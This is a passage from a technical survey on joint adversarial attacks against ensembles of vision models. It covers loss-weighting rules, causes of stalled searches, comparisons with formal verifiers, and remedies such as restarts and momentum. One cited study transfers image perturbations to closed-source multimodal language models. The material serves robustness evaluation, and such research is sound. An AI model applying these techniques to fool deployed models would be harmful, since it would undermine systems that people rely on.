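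### Opposite ways of changing the weights

Two papers from 2026 adjust the weights during the attack using nothing but each model's loss or score, and neither follows min-max.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, combine object detectors, which locate and label the things in an image. They reduce the weight of any detector whose loss is large:

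wₖ ← wₖ − ηLₖ

where η is a small step size, and then rescale the weights. A large loss means that the detector still resists the attack. Min-max would add a multiple of the loss where this rule subtracts one. If two detectors have equal weights and losses of 2 and 0.5, an η of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. With the losses held at those values, the harder detector would lose all its weight by the fourth update.

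This rule would be bad for fooling several models jointly, but it makes some sense for transfer, because a detector that resists everything may be unlike the unseen one, and optimizing against it could waste the perturbation. Removing the rule raised mean average precision (a measure of detection accuracy, which stronger attacks lower) by only 0.3 and 0.4 points on the two detectors under attack and 0.1 points on the unseen one. Changing which detectors served as surrogates shifted the average across all three detectors by up to 1.7 points.

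The other rule rewards recent progress. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attack a set of image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The attack tries to make an image's description resemble that of a chosen target image. For each of K encoders, let Aₖ be the current similarity score and Aₖ′ the previous one. The weights are

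rₖ = Aₖ / Aₖ′

wₖ = K · exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An encoder whose score has just grown most in relative terms gets the most weight, whether its score is high or low. The differences are usually mild. If one of five encoders improves by 10% and the others stay the same, its weight is 1.08 and theirs are 0.98. The ratio can swing more for an unrelated reason, because successive scores come from copies of the image at different brightness levels.

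Jia and colleagues then changed only the weights in the attack. They tested 100 image pairs on each of six unseen models that take both images and text. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the descriptions of the perturbed and target images similar enough.

| Weights | Average success |
|---|---|
| Equal | 80.0% |
| Random | 81.7% |
| Proportional to the current score | 83.2% |
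| Based on the change in score | 85.5% |

The random row is the most useful control. Random weights contain no information about the encoders, yet they beat equal weights by 1.7 points. The remaining 3.8 points of the gain are attributed to the information in the scores. Every model was measured on the same 100 pairs. The ranking is plausible, but a larger test could easily change it.

### The rule or the choice of models

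Of these experiments, Jia and colleagues' comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule, because it keeps the surrogates, the loss and the unseen models the same. The 2026 benchmark also uses the same surrogates for its main rules, but the rules differ in how many gradient computations they use. Xiong and colleagues controlled for computation on one set of surrogates and still found an advantage, but it didn't reappear on the benchmark's set.

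The rule for combining losses can affect transfer, but no rule reliably beats plain averaging, and the benefit seems to depend on how different the surrogates are. There is stronger evidence that the choice of models matters. In the benchmark, MBA gained 10.8 points on the unseen models while still averaging the losses, whereas the best change of rule gained 0.4.

None of these experiments varies only how far the attack pushes a model that is already fooled, so they don't show how far is best. An evaluator could test this with Carlini and Wagner's cutoff, which stops pushing a model once it is wrong by a margin of κ. Running the same attack with κ at 0, 2, 10 and no limit, holding out each model in turn, would show whether pushing further helps fool the held-out model or only the surrogates.

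## Where the search stalls and how to detect it

A joint attack stalls when it stops making progress while at least one model is still correct. There are four common causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

One cause of stalling is a nearly flat loss, such as the sigmoid of a large margin, which makes a model that is still correct contribute almost nothing to the update. As shown earlier, this matters little to a sign-based attack on one model, but with several models the larger gradients of the others dominate the update. Gradients can also vanish inside a model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces this to defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input, which has the same effect as making the network extremely deep.

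The search can also stall when gradients cancel, meaning that each model has a useful gradient but the weighted gradients add up to nearly zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that SMER and NAMEA, two of the transfer attacks from the last section, often do worse when they have to paint a pattern on a three-dimensional object. They say that having few values to adjust makes gradient conflicts more severe.

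Sometimes the search finds the lowest point of the combined loss, but a model is still correct there, so the objective is wrong. The plain sum had this problem in the earlier two-model example, where it led to (3, 0).

A search that uses sign steps of a fixed size can jump back and forth over its target, because every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size no matter how close the search already is.

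### A stall in one dimension

These causes can occur together, as in the following constructed example. The attacker controls one number, x, between −2 and 2, and starts at 0. The margins are

m₁ = 1 − 2x

m₂ = 1 + x up to x = 1, and 2 − 3(x − 1) after that

Both models are wrong when x is above 1.67. To get there from x = 0, the search has to raise model 2's margin from 1 to 2 before lowering it.

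| x | m₁ | m₂ | ELU weight of model 1 | Plain sum | Sum of ELUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.847 | −0.69 | 1.85 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.05 | −4 | −1.58 |

The sum of ELUs has a local minimum at x = 0.847. Model 1's margin changes twice as fast as model 2's, but its weight there has dropped to 0.5, so the two weighted gradients cancel. The sum rises by only 0.02 between this minimum and x = 1, then falls all the way to x = 2. Descent on the plain sum meets no such rise, so it reaches x = 2 and fools both models.

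Other rules stall even earlier. This table shows where a search from 0 ends if its steps are very small.

| Rule | Final x | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax weights, τ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.23 |
| Hinge | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ELU | 0.847 | −0.69 | 1.85 |
| Plain sum | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The search stalls sooner when a rule shifts more weight to the model that is harder to fool, because it has to worsen that model's margin before it can improve it. In the earlier examples, though, the same shift made it possible to fool the models jointly. An evaluator rarely knows in advance which situation applies, so running more than one rule is worthwhile.

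With ELU and a fixed step of 0.1, the search ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.9. With a step of 0.6, it visits 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, and fools both models. But a larger step doesn't always help. With a step of 0.9, the search alternates between 0 and 0.9 forever.

Random starts are more dependable. With small steps, any start above 1 succeeds and any start below 1 ends at 0.847, so a start drawn uniformly from the allowed range succeeds 25% of the time. With ten independent starts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If each start succeeds only 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 230 starts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

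Starting from 0, an attack on either model alone succeeds on the first attempt, because model 1 is wrong above 0.5 and model 2 is wrong below −1. The attack stalls only when it combines their losses, so evidence that restarts add little against single models may not apply to joint attacks.

### Cycles under fixed steps

Oscillation is common in real attacks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran sign-based PGD with a fixed step size on 12 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. When the attack failed on an image, it often cycled through the same few points on the boundary of the perturbation ball. The next step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever.

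They therefore stored a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped when one recurred. This gave exactly the same accuracy under attack as running all 1,000 iterations. It cut iterations by about 90% or more on eight of the twelve models and by 42% and 46% on two others, but by less than 2% on the remaining two.

The same test works for a joint attack with ELU. With min-max weights or momentum, the fingerprint must also include the weights or the accumulated gradient. The next step depends on those values, so the attack can return to an old point and then move in a new direction.

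Doldo and colleagues also describe a less exact sign of a cycle. When the search loops between two points, the cosine similarity between consecutive signed gradients settles at a constant, about 0.7 in one of their runs, while the similarity between those two steps apart settles at 1.

When the search cycles, an evaluator can test whether the step size is the problem by halving the step and continuing. In the earlier two-model example, ELU with a step of 0.5 alternated between (1.5, 2) and (1, 2.5). If the step is halved at either point, the search finds an input that fools both models four steps later. In the one-dimensional example, halving the step only brings the search closer to 0.847.

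### What a verifier found and the attacks missed

To measure how often joint attacks stall, we need to know which perturbation balls contain a joint error. Amir and colleagues used a complete verifier to check this. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, which gives 45 pairs per dataset. For each pair, they took 200 images that the networks classified correctly and six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. In total, they ran 108,000 queries to check whether a single input in the ball fools both networks.

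The table splits the counts given earlier by dataset. All three attacks used ELU.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted FGSM | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Targeted I-FGSM | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Untargeted I-FGSM | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Verifier | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

The best attack found 55% as many mutual errors as the verifier overall, 33% as many on MNIST and 67% as many on Fashion-MNIST. The images came from only one class per dataset, the digit 0 in MNIST and coats in Fashion-MNIST, so the proportions could differ for other classes.

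Amir and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the many small and medium budgets in the test, where they say gradient attacks perform poorly. Their scores for individual networks suggest other causes contribute too. The next table recovers the counts for the first MNIST ensemble from those scores. The ensemble's five members form ten pairs, which gives 2,000 queries per budget.

| Budget | Found by the verifier | Found by untargeted I-FGSM |
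|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 65 |
| 0.03 | 652 | 200 |
| 0.04 | 1,199 | 407 |
| 0.05 | 1,558 | 600 |
| 0.06 | 1,743 | 754 |

At the largest budget, the verifier found a mutual error in 87% of the balls, and the attack found one in 38%. The attack missed more than half of the balls that contain a mutual error, so the search is probably weak and not just unlucky with a few well-hidden points.

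### The effect on choosing members

The missed errors matter because Amir and colleagues use the counts to decide which networks belong in an ensemble. Each member's uniqueness score is 1 minus the average share of balls in which it has a mutual error with another member. A member with a low score tends to fail together with the others, so it is a candidate for replacement.

When an attack misses joint errors, these scores rise. Averaged over the six budgets, the first MNIST ensemble scored 83% under the best attack and 55% under the verifier, while the second scored 93% and 77%. The attack therefore made both ensembles look more diverse than they were and shrank the gap between them from 22 points to 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the two ensembles' scores differed by two points under the verifier but were almost identical under the best attack, at 58.66% and 58.67%.

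The attack did better at ranking the members within an ensemble. In the first MNIST ensemble, it picked the same weakest member as the verifier at every budget from 0.02 upwards. In the second Fashion-MNIST ensemble, the verifier ranked one member most distinctive at all six budgets, but the attack ranked a different one first at the two largest. A weak attack may therefore be good enough for choosing which member to replace, but its scores are not sound evidence that joint errors are rare.

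### Would a stronger attack close the gap?

A stronger attack would probably find many of the missing errors. Taking many steps and following the current rival class instead of a fixed one raised the MNIST count from 1,333 to 5,574. After such a large gain from basic changes, the attack is unlikely to have reached its limit. Amir and colleagues don't describe using random restarts or momentum. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of their pairs with a stronger attack, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain.

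Restarts alone may not be enough. Doldo and colleagues tested seven of their models with a limit of 500 iterations per image, restarting the attack from a random point whenever it entered a cycle. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. On four of the models, cycles had taken up most of the original runs, so many iterations were available for restarts. The small gain is therefore fair evidence that restarts add little against a single robust model, but weaker evidence about pairs of models.

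Attacks can also miss errors that are known to exist. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere nearby. They then searched for errors with AutoAttack and with PGD, which used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Neither attack found an error in 206 cases. On two networks where they measured the distance, the chosen inputs were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, compared with perturbation budgets of 0.2 and 0.5.

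A thousand failed restarts suggest that the chance of success per start is below about 0.3%, but they do not show whether an error exists. Zhou and colleagues deliberately hid the errors they studied and kept only those the attacks missed, so ordinary networks probably have fewer such errors. Their results show that some of the gap could remain under a much stronger attack, but they do not show that most of it would.

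### How far to trust the verifier

The verifier's count also understates the number of mutual errors. To save time, Amir and colleagues only checked whether each network could be made to prefer the class that came second on the original image. An input that leads a network to some third class doesn't count unless the runner-up also reaches the true class's score. When the verifier reports that no qualifying input exists, it rules out only this kind of mutual error. The untargeted attack could use any wrong class, so the gap may be wider than the table suggests if all mutual errors are counted.

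The query also accepts ties, where the true class and its rival have the same logit. Ties are unlikely to change the totals much, but because of them an evaluator should run both networks on every input the verifier returns.

The method works only on small networks. Those in the test had one hidden layer of 30 neurons, and each pairwise query had a two-hour limit. On MNIST, most pairwise queries took a few seconds and about 1% timed out, but the share reached 5% for the first ensemble at a budget of 0.05. Queries about all five members together were much harder, and 35% timed out after 24 hours. Unresolved queries count as finding no error, which is another reason to treat 49,978 as a lower bound.

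Verifiers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's new file format can describe questions about several networks at once. The old format couldn't, and Amir and colleagues had to join each pair of networks into one larger network first. The competition still limits each benchmark to six hours, for example 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each, so these tools remain better suited to checking a sample of an attack's failures than to replacing the attack.

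A verifier can also wrongly report that no error exists. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on their planted errors, with a time limit of 100 seconds. The verifiers missed most of the errors, and three sometimes reported a proof that no error existed. In two of those three, a bug in how a shared software library handled one type of layer caused the false reports.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes digit classifiers modified to behave differently in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which are 98.11% accurate in one and 0.11% accurate in the other. A proof for one kind of arithmetic may therefore not hold for the deployed model. These networks were deliberately modified, but an ordinary input close to a decision boundary can also change class when the software changes.

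Ladner and colleagues deal with this by rerunning every reported error in a fixed software environment. If an output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Someone testing several models could similarly require every margin to be below −0.0001 in the arithmetic the deployed models use.

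None of these recent projects compares a joint attack with a verifier, so the results from Amir and colleagues remain the most direct evidence on how often such attacks miss solutions that exist.

### What to record during a run

The final success rate doesn't show why a run failed, so it helps to record four things at each step: each model's margin, its effective weight, the length of its gradient, and the cosines between the models' gradients. A model's pull is its effective weight multiplied by its gradient length. These records usually point to one of the four causes.

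| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A correct model has almost no pull | Vanishing slope | Use logits, rescale the margins or raise the numerical precision |
| Strong pulls, but almost no combined gradient | Cancelling gradients | Restart, add momentum or change the weights |
| The combined loss falls while the largest margin rises | Wrong objective | Use a different rule |
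| The same points keep recurring | Fixed step size | Halve the step, then restart if that fails |

A rising largest margin is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the search has stalled. In the one-dimensional example, an attack using the plain sum also raises the largest margin for a while before fooling both models.

Once any method has found a joint error, the evaluator can better tell a bad search from a bad objective by comparing the combined loss at that input with the loss at the point where the run stalled. If the loss is lower at the joint error, the search failed to reach a better point that the objective correctly identifies. In the one-dimensional example, the sum of ELUs is −1.58 at x = 2 and 1.35 at the stall, so restarts make sense. If the loss is higher at the joint error, as with the plain sum in the earlier two-model example, the objective ranks the two points in the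 wrong order and more searching won't help.

The best attack missed at least 22,275 of the mutual errors that Amir and colleagues found with the verifier. Applying this test to the missed errors would show how often ELU itself caused the miss.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer an automatic test for runs that end too early. It tracks the lowest loss reached so far, L̂, and calculates

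D = (L̂ₙ₋₁₀ − L̂ₙ) / (highest L̂ − lowest L̂)

where n is the number of the last iteration. If D is 1% or more, the attack was still improving and needs more iterations or a larger step.

With several models, this test should use the largest margin as well as the combined loss. In the plain sum's run to (3, 0), the combined loss falls at every step, so checking that loss alone would suggest running more iterations. But the largest margin rises from 1 to 4 during the same run and never falls below its starting value.

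Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point of a run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This is especially a problem in a joint attack, where a step that fools one model can make another correct again, so the attack should save the first input that fools every model.

Plotting the number of joint errors against iterations, and separately against restarts, is also useful. If either curve is still rising at the end, the reported count is too low. If both are flat, the evaluator should change the rule or the targets before concluding that the models are robust. Attacks on a single model usually succeed early. In the tests by Doldo and colleagues, the median number of iterations to success was two or three on every model, although a few images took far longer.

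### Checks for misleading gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that misled the attacks. They broke six of them completely and one partially. They list several warning signs, which need only small changes for joint attacks:

- A one-step attack finds more joint errors than an iterated one.
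- Inputs made against a substitute model, or against just one member, fool the whole set more often than the joint attack does.
- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 points per ball, finds joint errors where the attack finds none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no budget at all.

The last sign works for joint fooling because, without a budget, the attacker could replace a cat with a dog that every model recognises. A joint error therefore exists, and if the search doesn't find one, the attack must be what failed. This check detects the failure of the plain sum in the earlier two-model example. Without limits on x and y, the search raises x forever, which makes model 2 more and more confident in the right answer.

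Random sampling would reveal the stall in the one-dimensional example, since 8% of the allowed range fools both models. With thousands of coordinates, the points that fool both models can fill such a small share of the ball that random sampling almost never hits one, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

An attack can pass several of these checks and still be weak. In the experiment by Amir and colleagues, iterating helped on both datasets and larger budgets produced many more joint errors, yet the best attack still missed a large share of the joint errors. Pintor and colleagues likewise say that their indicators detect known kinds of failure but can't establish that a model is robust.

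### Getting a stalled search moving

Restarting as soon as a cycle appears loses little progress, because the remaining iterations would have been wasted. The starting points should be spread across the ball, and some can come from attacks on single models. A point that fools the hardest model may be a better starting point than the original image.

Momentum can carry a search over a small hump. One common version scales each gradient to the same length, adds it to a running total, and steps by the total's sign. In the one-dimensional example with ELU and a step of 0.1, nine gradients in a row push x up. The gradient reverses at 0.9, but the total still pushes x up, so the search continues past 1 and fools both models. If the attack halves the old total before adding each new gradient, the search turns back at 0.9.

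Evidence from real attacks is mixed. Doldo and colleagues compared plain PGD with Auto-PGD, which uses momentum. Auto-PGD was stronger on two of seven models and weaker on the other five. On four of those five, it left accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than plain PGD did. The gap is so large that the settings may not have suited Auto-PGD.

Changing the strength of the discount during a run can also help. With ELU(cm), the stall in the one-dimensional example disappears when c is below 0.69, because model 1 then keeps enough weight to push the search past x = 1. The earlier example where ELU picked the wrong point needs c above 2.78, so no single value works for both. A run that starts with c = 0.5 and switches to c = 5 after 20 steps of size 0.1 fools both models in each example. Starting with a plain sum and switching to a sharp discount later is a similar approach.

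The last option is to change the target classes. Suppose a model's margin is 1 against class B and 3 against class C. The attack can lower the margin against B to 0.2 at best, but it can lower the margin against C to −1 by moving in a different direction. An attack that always targets the highest-scoring wrong class pursues B and stalls with the model still correct, whereas one that targets C succeeds. Trying every combination of target classes takes a lot of computation, but limiting each of two models to its three highest-scoring wrong classes leaves only nine combinations. These runs should supplement the untargeted attack, which can still find misclassifications into the classes they leave out.
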